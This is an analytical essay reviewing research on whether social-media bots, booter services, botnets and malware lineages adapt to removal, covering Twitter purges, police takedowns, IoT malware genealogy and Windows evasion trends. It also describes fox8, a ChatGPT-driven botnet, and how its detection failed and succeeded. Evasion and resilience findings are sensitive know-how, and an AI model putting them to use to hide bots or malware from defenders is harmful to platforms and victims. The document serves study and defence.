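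Most of the bots came from collections that Cresci and colleagues had used. Six of those collections originally held 9,833 accounts, but only 2,301 of these appear in the later study. Twitter had removed almost all of the scam-link group, and none of that group appears. Bots that Twitter removed early are therefore probably scarce in the sample, so the apparent trend in behaviour could partly reflect which accounts were left to collect.

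### Long-lived accounts that Twitter caught later

*Badly Evolved?* (Alfifi and Caverlee, 2017) used a dataset of every Arabic tweet from 2015, including those from accounts that Twitter later suspended. Twitter suspended about 6.2 million accounts, or 23% of all active ones. Half of the suspended accounts had tweeted only once, and about 90% lasted less than 40 days.

The study focuses on 17,909 unusually long-lived accounts that opened in 2015 and tweeted in at least six different months before Twitter suspended them. Many mixed spam links with posts about football, news or religion. The long-lived accounts repeated themselves less and posted fewer links than accounts that lasted under a month. Some supported the terrorist group ISIS, and people may have run those by hand rather than with bots.

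Alfifi and Caverlee then asked whether these accounts had started out legitimate. They trained a classifier to tell them from legitimate accounts. It was right 85% of the time with an account's whole history and 82% of the time with only the first tenth, so most of the accounts had looked suspicious almost from the beginning.

This is better evidence for sorting than for learning. Accounts that were less conspicuous from the start lasted longer, much as in the earlier example of 1,000 accounts. Shortly before Twitter suspended them, the accounts repeated themselves a little more and used a few more hashtags, which is the opposite of what we would expect from bots learning to hide. Bots that Twitter never caught would have counted as legitimate accounts, so we can't learn about the best-hidden ones from this study.

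### Throwaway accounts

An operator can also accept early removal and try to finish the work before it happens. Cola and colleagues contrast this with building sophisticated accounts, which cost more to prepare. In their data, Twitter suspended 24.5% of new accounts within three weeks and 4.6% of the remaining accounts over the rest of the two-year period. The daily risk of suspension was nearly 200 times as high in the first three weeks as afterwards, either because Twitter watched new accounts more closely or because the worst accounts were suspended first.

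About 78% of the accounts suspended in those three weeks did nothing that the researchers could detect. But among the accounts that Twitter suspended on their first day, those that posted had a median of 7 original tweets that day, compared with 2 for accounts that survived the three weeks. Those that followed others had a median of 62 follows, compared with 8.

Accounts that Twitter suspended or that their owners deactivated within three weeks produced more than 10% of the tweets from all the new accounts. The true share may be higher, because the researchers sampled activity at intervals and could miss what an account did just before it disappeared.

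Lifespan is a poor measure of success for an operator who uses throwaway accounts. If a throwaway account costs a tenth as much as a human-like one, it only has to do a tenth as much work to be equally good value. Cola and colleagues measured activity but not prices, so we can't tell which approach was better value.

### Purges and reserves

*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* identified 212,916 bots that pushed slogans onto Twitter's list of trending topics. These "astrobots", named after "astroturfing" (faking popular support), were long-lived and easy to replace. Among those still on Twitter in February 2023, 65% had first taken part more than a year after their creation, and only 14% within three months.

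Twitter purged these bots in bulk six or seven times from 2018 onwards (the paper gives both figures). New bots then started in batches, often on accounts that were already at least a year old. More than 10,000 bots stopped during the largest purge, in October and November 2021. Fake trends had made up about 30% of the daily top five trends that year. Their share fell to 10% by March 2022 but was back at 20% by November.

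Quieter bots don't seem to have survived the purges more often than busier ones. About 40% of accounts had disappeared by 2023, whether the researchers had seen them in one attack or in more than 20. But accounts that last longer have time for more attacks, which could hide a higher risk of removal for busier ones.

*Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examines 43 influence operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021, and finds that different campaigns used the same services to control their accounts. A service used by several campaigns could therefore have kept operating after Twitter suspended the accounts of one.

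### Is it an arms race?

Bots can seem to become more human even if their operators learn nothing. A detector trained on old bots will miss new kinds, including ones that nobody designed to evade it. The obvious bots may also have gone, leaving researchers to study the rest. Researchers often describe an arms race instead, in which operators learn from each new detector. Few of the studies have the data to tell these explanations apart.

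| Study | Includes accounts removed early | Follows the same accounts | Records what operators did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci and colleagues | Mostly not | Only whether they survived | No |
| Alfifi and Caverlee | Yes | Yes, during 2015 | No |
| Astrobot study | Yes | First and last attacks | Yes |
| Cola and colleagues | Yes | Closely for 21 days, then once after two years | No |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Mostly not | No | No |

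The astrobot study gives the best evidence that operators respond to removal, because new batches of astrobots appeared soon after purges. It recorded operators replacing accounts rather than disguising them better. But the study identified astrobots by a distinctive way of posting, so any operator who changed tactics would have dropped out of the data. The old tactics were still producing a fifth of the top trends in late 2022, so many operators evidently had no need to change them.

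Cresci and colleagues' results suggest that bots escaped detection more because detectors were limited than because operators learned to evade them. A classifier trained on the 2009 spambots recognised only 17% of the politician's bots and 41% of the Amazon group. The politician's bots that BotOrNot missed dated on average from 2012, before BotOrNot appeared in May 2014. Their operator could not have created them to evade BotOrNot, but might have adjusted them later or designed them to evade Twitter's own filters.

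Convincing evidence of learning would be a change in exactly the features that a new filter targeted, soon after the filter came into use. The change should appear within accounts or in an operator's next batch, but not among similar bots that never faced the filter. None of these studies includes such a comparison. I think operators probably learn, since they have a strong incentive to, but yearly trends in bot behaviour are poor evidence of it.

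### Accounts run by language models

Repeated text revealed many earlier bots, but a language model can write new text for every post. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency and three dubious websites. They named the botnet fox8 after one of the sites. Some accounts exposed it by posting ChatGPT refusals that identified the writer as an AI language model.

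Botometer recognised almost none of the fox8 accounts because its developers had trained that version before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's text detector looked promising on a test set of fox8 bots and older human accounts. But when Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815. They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious.

The botnet's accounts were much easier to recognise as a group than individually, because they linked to the same sites, followed one another and mixed posts, replies and retweets in similar proportions. As with the social spambots of 2017, making each account more convincing had not hidden the coordination.

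Most fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, far older than ChatGPT, so an account's age is a poor guide to how long the program running it has survived. Yang and Menczer found the accounts through operators' mistakes, and they warned that other operators might be more careful. They also did not measure how long the accounts lasted. For both reasons, we can't determine from fox8 whether language models help bots survive.

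By 2026 researchers had turned to detectors built for such accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) combines the meaning of posts with patterns of behaviour. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, describes defenders using language models too, for example to detect bots in several languages. Elmas mentions another proposal to rely on an account's history, because it is harder to fake than posts. The astrobots and fox8 suggest that checking only an account's age is not enough, since an operator can obtain an old account. A sudden change in behaviour might still reveal the bot.

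Elmas notes that X's ad revenue sharing now inadvertently rewards bot farms, while language models have made convincing text almost free to produce. An account that nobody notices earns nothing under this scheme, so some operators may prefer conspicuous accounts that earn money quickly and are cheap to replace.

### After the data closed

Twitter restricted access to its data just as these accounts were appearing. *Social Bots* reports that many research projects stopped. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reports that the company also threatened to sue researchers who kept their old datasets, and that nobody can reliably test a detector for X without current data. Botometer went from about 520 checks a day in June 2023 to none by early July. It returned in September 2024, but only to provide past scores.

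X also stopped showing which app had sent a post. Pote and colleagues found that this information modestly but consistently improved detection of coordinated accounts. It also helped them connect separate campaigns to the same service, which is hard to do from the posts alone.

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company reported that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam accounts. Musk said that 33% of visible accounts were. The two figures cover different populations, and neither measures how long a bot lasts or what kind of bot the platform removes.

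Outsiders can still detect some account removals, as Elmas did when he looked up his 5,000 accounts in 2026. But he knew which accounts to look up because people had checked them before access closed. To study accounts opened since then, researchers would need a new list of accounts as they were registered, including those that X removed within hours. Cola and colleagues could make such a list in 2020 only because Twitter's old interface let them find accounts within seconds of registration.

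## Botnets and attack services: evidence from takedowns

A takedown is a coordinated operation to seize or disable the infrastructure behind a botnet or an illegal service. Police usually take over domain names and servers, and sometimes arrest the operators. They often also redirect traffic from the infected machines to a server that investigators control, called a "sinkhole", so that the operator can no longer send orders. They rarely touch the infected machines themselves, which belong to the victims.

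Police announce takedowns, whereas platforms often purge bots without saying so. Researchers therefore know when a takedown happened and can compare the weeks before and after it, much as in an experiment. The comparison is imperfect because police choose their targets, usually leave no similar group untouched for comparison, and often act just before Christmas, when the number of attacks changes anyway.

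### Attack services that returned within days

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, for about $20 a month. Some customers are teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games or disrupt school exams.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two waves of booter domain seizures by American, British and Dutch police. In December 2022 police seized the domains of 48 large booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 they seized the domains of 11, including nine booters whose domains they had also seized in December. The researchers hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so they could log everyone who tried to visit.

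| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time until return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to running on it | 8 hours | 2 hours |

Vu and colleagues suggest that operators were better prepared the second time, because they got new domains running faster. But the median time until return more than doubled, and the samples were too small for a reliable statistical test.

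The rise in the share of booters that returned, from 52% to 100%, is also weak evidence of learning. The first wave had already driven out the operators who were willing to quit, and police could seize a booter again only if it had returned after the first seizure. This is sorting, as in the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, but here the survivors differed in their operators' commitment and not necessarily in their software.

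The booters that returned made little effort to hide. Hiding from police would also have made them hard for customers to find. After the first wave, 19 of the 25 used almost the same name as before with a different ending, and operators announced the new addresses on the messaging service Telegram.

Operators may have started moving beyond the reach of the American authorities. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, although the second wave included only 13 domains. One booter in the first wave did benefit from its location. Its hosting and domains were all outside the United States, so the American authorities left it to local police.

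### Lost customers and recovering attacks

Operators replaced a seized website in about a day, but most customers did not follow. The domains that returned after the first wave received 80–90% fewer visits than the seized ones had. A booter that was offline for 19 hours in the 142 days between the waves was available more than 99% of the time, so measuring only uptime would have missed most of the damage.

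Website visits are an imperfect measure of sales because some customers order attacks through software instead. One of these customers, probably a reseller, was still sending requests to a booter months after it was seized, apparently without noticing.

Attacks fell less than visits did. Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks dropped 20–40% after the first wave, using data from two networks of decoy machines (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and the totals that booters advertise. They also modelled the usual trend and seasonal changes. The last column below converts their model's coefficients into percentages. UDP and TCP are two ways of sending internet traffic, and booters often exploit UDP.

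| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Estimated effect of the first wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (UDP) | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
| AmpPot (UDP) | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
| NETSCOUT (UDP) | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
| NETSCOUT (TCP) | 300,000 | 240,000 | −1%, not significant |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

These estimates are uncertain. For Hopscotch, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% fall to a 62% fall. Christmas may explain part of the drop, because Hopscotch and NETSCOUT also recorded significant falls in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper bound.

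The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Even a 40% reduction for all six weeks would have prevented only about 5% of a year's attacks. The second wave of takedowns had no significant effect in any of the sources.

New, smaller booters made up for the lost attacks, and some users may have switched to other methods of attack. The returning booters probably did not cause the recovery, since they had lost most of their visitors. Two major booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves but grew no faster than before. Both domains and sellers were therefore replaceable, as operators set up new domains and new sellers replaced those who had quit.

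### Three malware operations in 2015

A booter needs a public website, but other criminal operations can keep most of their infrastructure hidden. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) followed three malware operations that police targeted in late 2015. The researchers used a year of download records, sampled one day a week, from 12 million customers of the security company Symantec.

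Dridex, which stole bank logins, grew while police were trying to disrupt it. Police arrested one of its operators in August and ran a sinkhole from October to December. Over that period Dridex spread from more and more servers, many in the United States, and its activity did not start to decline until March. Ife and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been retaliating. A simpler possibility is that police disabled the servers that sent commands to infected machines, while other servers were spreading Dridex.

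Dorkbot, a family of worms, used fewer servers for a short time after a seizure in December, then carried on as erratically as before. Its operators replaced almost all of its files every week, and Symantec's systems rated those files as less suspicious than those of the other two operations. Replacing files so often probably helped Dorkbot evade detection, but it was not clearly a response to the takedown.

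Upatre mainly installed other malware, especially a bank-fraud program called Dyre. Its activity fell sharply after Russian police arrested Dyre's operators in November. The following April, a wider range of malware began to install Upatre, and it switched to new domains clustered on fewer servers. If takedowns reliably favoured designs that are harder to remove, we would expect Upatre to have spread its domains across more servers.

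Ife and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about causes. They tracked whole malware families, each of which may have had several operators, and they had no similar operations untouched by police for comparison. They also cite a 2015 study of spam by Edwards and colleagues, in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but those that included seizures worked best in the long run. The booter study also found a duration of six weeks, but this may be a coincidence because the two studies measured different things.

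### Why Emotet returned and Necurs did not

*Beheading Hydras* (2013), by Yacin Nadji and colleagues, examined takedowns of Kelihos, Zeus and 3322.org and found that some worked and others had no significant long-term impact. Kelihos was a spam botnet, Zeus was a kit that many gangs used to build botnets, and 3322.org was a Chinese provider of web addresses that many unrelated kinds of malware relied on.

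They also assessed 45 botnets that were active at the time and concluded that seizing domain names alone would probably disable 42 of them. So after several years of takedowns, most of these botnets still had no good backup for their domains. Many operators presumably found it cheaper to risk a takedown than to prepare for one.

The Kelihos botnet kept returning until police caught its operator. Microsoft disabled it in September 2011, and a new version appeared within months. Security companies disabled that version in March 2012, and another soon followed. Kelihos ended in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested the operator and American authorities took control of the infected machines.

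Emotet, a botnet whose operators installed malware for other gangs, survived the loss of nearly all its copies. Police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021 and used them to delete the program from infected machines that April. Emotet was back by November, after another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on machines TrickBot already controlled.

Necurs, another large botnet that sent spam and malware, did not make a similar comeback after Microsoft led a takedown in March 2020. Microsoft had worked out about six million web addresses that infected machines would try to contact over the next two years, so that registries could block them.

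Arrests may explain the end of Kelihos, but they don't explain why Emotet returned and Necurs didn't. Ukrainian police raided people suspected of maintaining Emotet's servers, whereas nobody announced any arrests over Necurs. Blocking the addresses cut Necurs off from its old machines, but that doesn't explain the difference either, because Emotet had also lost its old machines and was able to start again.

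Demand seems a more likely explanation. In 2021 ransomware gangs still wanted the access that Emotet could sell them. Necurs had been mostly quiet for about a year before its takedown, so its operators may already have moved on. If so, the takedown did less to end Necurs than it seems to have done. These are only three botnets, though, and they differed in many other ways.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

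On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers behind four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police targeted their operators. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, the four had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly household equipment such as webcams and routers. The operators sold access to other criminals. Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands.

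Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version of Kimwolf on 3 February 2026, before the seizure. This version gave infected devices extra ways to reach the operator, which Unit 42 says the developers added in response to server takedowns in December 2025. In August, *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) described Kimwolf as reborn, although the new version predated the seizure.

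This is the clearest case here of developers redesigning a program because of removals. To tell whether the new design worked, we would need to know how many copies of the old and new versions were still in contact with an operator after March.

It is also unclear who runs the new version. In May, police arrested a Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf, and CyberScoop reports that the new version could come from the same group or from newcomers using a well-known name. CyberScoop also describes Kimwolf as an offshoot of Aisuru, whereas Unit 42 treats them as two names for the same botnet.

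Reports on the number of attacks after March do not settle whether the takedown worked:

- In June, CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported that the situation in Russia had not improved. The claim came from StormWall, a company that sells protection against these attacks.
- In September, Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, reported that attacks were becoming less frequent, partly because of police action, but more intense.
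- Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million attacks on networks between July and September, according to Divya (2026), in *Hackers Launch Over 18 Million DDoS Attacks in Three Months, Cloudflare Reports*. That is a lot of attacks, but a single quarter's total can't show a trend.

None of these reports estimates how many attacks there would have been without the takedown, as Vu and colleagues did for booters.

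### The program or the people

In most of these cases, what survived was not the running program but something that allowed people to rebuild it or replace it.

| Target | What the takedown removed | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that returned | Domains and most visitors | The business, on a smaller scale |
| The booter market | About half of the sites | Demand, and enough sellers to meet it |
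| Kelihos, 2011 and 2012 | Control of infected machines | The operator and the code |
| Emotet, 2021 | Servers and nearly all copies | The code, some of the people and a partner botnet |
| Necurs, 2020 | The operator's route back to infected machines | Infected machines, but no active business |
| Kimwolf, 2026 | Servers of earlier versions | The lineage, possibly under new operators |

Sality is the best example of a program that was itself resilient. It had no central server, and Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long life to that design. The other operations lasted mostly because they were easy to rebuild. Someone had kept the code, could get new domains or machines, and could still reach customers or partners.

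A botnet's code can also outlast a takedown without the original operator. American authorities disrupted the Moobot botnet in 2024, but *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes a server containing Moobot's source code and records of recent attacks. Anyone who obtained that code could start a new botnet.

Botnets and booters that returned after a takedown were not usually harder to remove. Police seized nine of the returning booters a second time, and Kelihos's second version lasted only a few months. Similarly, the astrobots that returned after Twitter's purges were mostly new accounts using old tactics. Kimwolf's developers, however, did try to make it harder to disable.

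### Are takedowns futile?

There is a fairly strong case that takedowns are futile if the goal is to reduce attacks permanently. In April 2026 American authorities seized eight more booter domains. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* reports more than 100 seized domains and more than 11 defendants in four years, but says that booters have "continued to proliferate".

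Arrests don't stop other operators either. The U.S. Justice Department (2025) charged an Oregon man in August 2025 with running the Rapper Bot botnet. Seven months later, Aisuru and the other three botnets had more than three million devices between them.

Takedowns can put individual services out of business even when the market recovers. After the first wave of booter seizures, 23 of the 48 booters never returned. Two of their operators openly gave up and tried to sell their domains and source code or find freelance work. Vu and colleagues also found that messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week over two months.

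Police also tried to make customers distrust the sellers. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them they were breaking the law. After it revealed the scheme in March 2023, users of a hacking forum began telling each other to avoid such sites. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on the forum than research from five years earlier had found, and much less belief that booters were legal. These conclusions are based on a small number of posts, and people who post about the risk may still buy attacks.

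The evidence that warnings can reduce demand is better. From December 2017 to June 2018 the agency spent only a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling British users who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. Most takedown studies lack a comparison of this kind. The benefit disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

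The April 2026 seizures came with a similar advertising campaign, so it will be hard to tell which had any effect. In future operations, police could separate the effects by running the adverts in some countries a few weeks before others, or by first seizing a randomly chosen half of the booters on their list.

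## Malware families over decades

Most takedown studies cover weeks or months, which is too short to show whether a botnet's descendants become harder to remove. To find out, researchers compare versions of a malware family, a group of programs similar enough to suggest common descent. Some of the best-studied families infect the internet of things (IoT), which includes routers, cameras and other household devices. *Classification of cyber attacks on IoT and ubiquitous computing devices* (2023) traces their ancestry to Hydra, a program from 2008.

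### Reconstructing descent from code

Malware authors rarely record what they copied, so researchers infer it from shared code, much as biologists infer kinship from shared DNA. In *The Tangled Genealogy of IoT Malware*, Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues (2020) analysed 93,652 malicious files, or samples, submitted to VirusTotal between January 2015 and August 2018. VirusTotal scans files with many antivirus programs.

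Cozzi and colleagues first tried to group the samples by general features, but the groups were too noisy to be useful. They then compared the samples' functions, which are sections of code that each do one job, and treated samples that shared many functions as close relatives. They drew a family tree for each type of processor, linking the samples so that the total difference between linked samples was as small as possible.

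These trees show which programs are similar, but not which came first. A sample's date is usually the day somebody first submitted it, and malware can circulate for months before that. A tree also connects any two samples by a single path, so it can't properly represent a program that combines code from two families.

The method works only if authors have not disguised their code. Most IoT malware authors had not, and about half of the samples still contained the original function names. Tracing is getting harder, though, because authors now reuse so much code, with small changes to avoid detection, that analysts can't keep up by hand. *Tracking the IoT botnets bloodline* therefore uses language models to help compare functions.

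### What leaked source code does to inheritance

The sample included 90 families, but Gafgyt, Mirai and Tsunami made up most of it. The source code of all three is available online.

| Family | Share of samples | Possible variants | Variants confirmed from source code | Average span of a variant | Longest span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gafgyt | 50% | 1,428 | 140 | 283 days | 1,210 days |
| Mirai | 36% | 386 | 57 | 103 days | 661 days |
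| Tsunami | 4% | 210 | 27 | 422 days | 1,261 days |

The last two columns show how long samples of a variant kept appearing on VirusTotal. Cozzi and colleagues suggest that fast-changing families such as Mirai produce short-lived variants, but the study's end date may explain much of the short lifespans. Mirai's source code became public 23 months before the data ended, so no variant built from it could have been observed for more than about 700 days, and one was observed for 661. Many other Mirai variants appeared only in 2018.

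*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) follows Mirai from its first weeks. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours and peaked at 600,000. It was developed from Gafgyt, and its password list included most of Gafgyt's. After one of Mirai's creators published the code on a hacking forum in September 2016, competing operators produced dozens of variants.

Once a program's source code is published, even people who don't know its author can copy its traits. About half of the IoT samples matched published source code at least in part, but only 740 matched a published version completely, so people were evidently copying the code and then changing it. They also copied single functions from one family into another. A Tsunami variant called Capsaicin and a Gafgyt variant called Angels both use Mirai's code for choosing which addresses to scan. Mirai descends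 from Gafgyt, so Angels brought a descendant's code back into the older family.

Leaked code lets a program inherit from many others, which makes malware less Darwinian in Boudry and Friederich's sense. But it probably lets useful traits spread faster, because a malware author can copy a good idea without waiting for one lineage to displace another.

Mirai's descendants keep its basic method of looking for household devices with default passwords or outdated software, according to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a 2026 report by Censys, a company that scans the internet. Most of the additions extend this method. Mirai originally tried 62 combinations of username and password, and Antonakakis and colleagues found 371 different passwords across its variants. Some variants also tried to avoid detection better than Mirai did, or were harder to cut off from their operators.

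Some later programs dropped whole parts of earlier designs. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) counts Hajime and Mozi as descendants of Mirai, although their infected devices communicate directly with each other and do not need a central server. They may have taken ideas from Mirai more than code. Cozzi and colleagues found only one function that Hajime shared with Mirai, and the first known Mozi sample contained parts of Gafgyt. *Tracking the IoT botnets bloodline* describes a botnet variant that had lost the ability to spread, so, like the parasites in Tierra, it depends on something else to copy it, presumably its operator.

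### Did evasion become more common?

The best figures on malware evasion are for Windows. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) ran 183,340 Windows programs in a controlled environment and recorded which ones tried to detect or obstruct analysis. To measure how evasion changed over time, it used 20,000 malware samples from each of five years and let no family exceed 5% of a year's samples.

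| Year | Samples that used evasion | Average number of techniques per evasive sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 32.0% | 1.7 |
| 2017 | 32.0% | 1.9 |
| 2018 | 29.8% | 1.9 |
| 2019 | 35.8% | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 40.4% | 2.1 |

The corresponding share for legitimate software was 8.4%. Evasion became more common only in the last two years, and most malware still showed none. Of the malware from groups that attack chosen targets, 29.6% was evasive, a share no higher than for other malware.

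Malware's methods of evasion also changed. Malware became less likely to check for virtual machines, the simulated computers on which researchers often run it, and more likely to check for tools that analysts use to inspect programs. Maffia and colleagues suggest that malware that refuses to run on virtual machines now misses too many victims, because businesses use them widely. If so, operators used this form of evasion less because it lost them victims, even if it still worked against researchers.

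Some authors make their malware evasive by wrapping it in commercial or free tools that compress or protect programs. This lets them add several evasive traits at once without inheriting or inventing any of them. The games industry uses some of the same tools against piracy. The study's figures suggest that samples wrapped in recognisable tools account for about half of the 8-percentage-point rise in evasion between 2016 and 2020.

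Evasion also varied within families. Of 697 families collected over one month, 472 included at least one evasive sample, but only 33 consisted entirely of evasive samples. Selection could act on such variation, but the researchers did not measure whether the evasive samples lasted longer. *An In-kernel Forensics Engine for Investigating Evasive Attacks* (2025) mentions similar research by Galloro and colleagues, who studied how evasion changes within families and found it less common in legitimate software.

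The yearly figures cover only malware that at least ten antivirus programs had recognised, so they leave out the malware that was best at evading detection. The researchers could also detect only techniques that somebody had already documented. The true level of evasion could therefore be higher, and it is hard to say how fast it is rising.

Comparing malware on Windows and on internet of things (IoT) devices gives some support to the idea that removal leads to evasion. Windows malware is so commonly disguised that the kind of comparison Cozzi and colleagues made often fails on it. IoT malware faces much less antivirus software, because many of the devices can't run it, and most of its code is undisguised. The earlier model predicts this, since hiding brings little benefit when few copies are removed. But Windows malware also has a longer history and different victims, so removal may not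 be the whole explanation.

### Infections that outlived their operators

Some malware keeps running after its operators lose control of it or lose interest. The worm Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, but a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. A group of companies and researchers then blocked the addresses from which Conficker received commands, and the attackers eventually abandoned it.

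*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used records of infected machines trying to contact those addresses between February 2009 and September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, so it took about 18 months to halve.

Such infections are hard to count because many internet providers change their customers' IP addresses. The logs contain 223 million addresses for 2009 alone, far more than the number of infected machines. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted addresses hour by hour to reduce the chance of counting the same machine twice.

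The same problem affects a more recent case, a worm version of the spying program PlugX. Slashdot's *Millions of IPs Remain Infected By USB Worm* reports that its creator had abandoned the only address from which it took orders, for unclear reasons. In September 2023, researchers from the security company Sekoia took over that address for about the price of a beer, according to *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024). SoS-VO's *Researchers Sinkhole PlugX Malware Server With 2.5 Million Unique IPs* reports that 2,495,297 IP addresses contacted it over the next six months. But SecurityWeek reports that Sekoia saw only slightly more than 100,000 in early April, so the number of machines infected at any one time was probably far below 2.5 million.

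The FBI's later cleanup supports the same conclusion. Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* reports that at least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but the FBI deleted PlugX from only about 4,258 computers and networks. Owners may have already cleaned or replaced some of the other machines.

Mozi is the most active of the three, although many people considered it finished after somebody sent its devices an update in late 2023 that shut the malware down. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026) found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day over ten months, mostly in 2025. Earlier studies found about 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. The studies used different methods, so it is unclear how much lasting damage the shutdown did to Mozi.

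### What kept them alive

Conficker shrank while Mozi held steady, even though both could spread without an operator. An infection sustains itself only if each infected machine infects, on average, at least one more before somebody cleans it or it goes offline. Conficker sometimes reinfected cleaned machines, as the Honeynet Project reported, but not often enough to replace its losses.

Half of all Mozi infections lasted less than about ten hours, and the average was 49 hours. Mozi therefore has to infect several thousand devices a day to stay the same size. It can do this partly because it has not run out of vulnerable devices. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, probably because old devices had come online. Censys found that more than 500,000 machines still ran Boa, web server software that its developers discontinued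 in 2005. Owners usually can't fix such devices themselves and have to wait for a manufacturer's update, which may never come.

Conficker depended more on machines that stayed infected for years. Asghari and colleagues found that technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation in infections between countries. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect, and cleanup seemed even slower than the replacement of Windows XP.

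Lack of interest in removing Conficker probably also helped it survive. Asghari and colleagues suspect that some internet providers thought a disabled botnet was not worth the cost of contacting customers. This is a form of tolerance, although Conficker, unlike Googlebot, offered nobody any benefit. Leaving the infections in place was also riskier than it looked, because some of the same machines were infected with another botnet, GameOver Zeus.

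PlugX was technically easy to remove because the worm had a command for deleting itself. But Sekoia let each country's authorities decide whether to use the command on machines there, and offered them access for three months at a time. According to The Record, copies on USB drives and on networks without an internet connection could survive even after the command was used.

### Competition between malware

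Malware can also be removed by other malware. Before Mirai, a program called Carna searched the devices it infected for a rival, LightAidra, and tried to delete it, according to *Turning Internet of Things(IoT) into Internet of Vulnerabilities (IoV)* (2017). Mirai shuts down several competitors, including other variants of Mirai. The security company Avast examined seven later variants and found that five had extended the original's measures for keeping other malware out.

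Many rival operators want the same devices. Trend Micro, another security company, calls the contest over home routers a "worm war". It resumes every time a device restarts, because a restart wipes Mirai from memory but leaves the weak password in place. The security consultant Ken Munro told The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017) that individual Mirai botnets stayed small mainly because operators had to race to reinfect the same devices after each restart.

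Mirai held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices even though restarting a device removed the infection. A version that survived restarts would have kept devices longer, but it might have needed different code for different devices. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute Mirai's success partly to its simplicity, which allowed it to run on many kinds of hardware. Reinfecting devices probably took Mirai's operators less effort than making each infection last.

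Mirai, though, might not have lasted without its operators. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (Griffioen, 2020) used 7,500 decoy devices to record 300 million infection attempts and concluded that Mirai and its variants would die out unless people kept starting new infections. Mirai probably differs from Mozi in this way because it relied on an operator's servers to install new copies, whereas devices infected with Mozi supply the copies themselves.

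Competition of this kind may favour speed and the ability to exclude rivals more than the ability to hide from defenders. But none of these studies compared otherwise similar variants with and without measures against rivals. A researcher could do so by recording how long each variant kept control of the same model of decoy device. Griffioen found that malware authors adopted their competitors' strategies over time, so a successful trait can spread by imitation even if the lineage that introduced it dies out.

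Competition does not necessarily reduce the total amount of malware. According to a Nokia report cited by Censys, Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets after the March 2026 takedown, while the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to 8–9 million.

### Has malware become hardier?

These families show no clear trend towards hardier malware. Conficker interfered with security software in 2008 and had more elaborate defences than Mirai eight years later. Mirai's copies disappeared whenever a device restarted, yet it was more widely imitated. Evasion rose modestly on Windows, but over too short a period to establish a long-term trend.

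*Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022) reports "a surprising lack of sophistication and evolution" among attackers. Perhaps they have little reason to improve while simple methods still work. Censys similarly attributes Mirai's long life to a steady supply of vulnerable devices rather than to technical sophistication. If manufacturers cut off that supply, the surviving malware might become more sophisticated, but there might also be much less of it.

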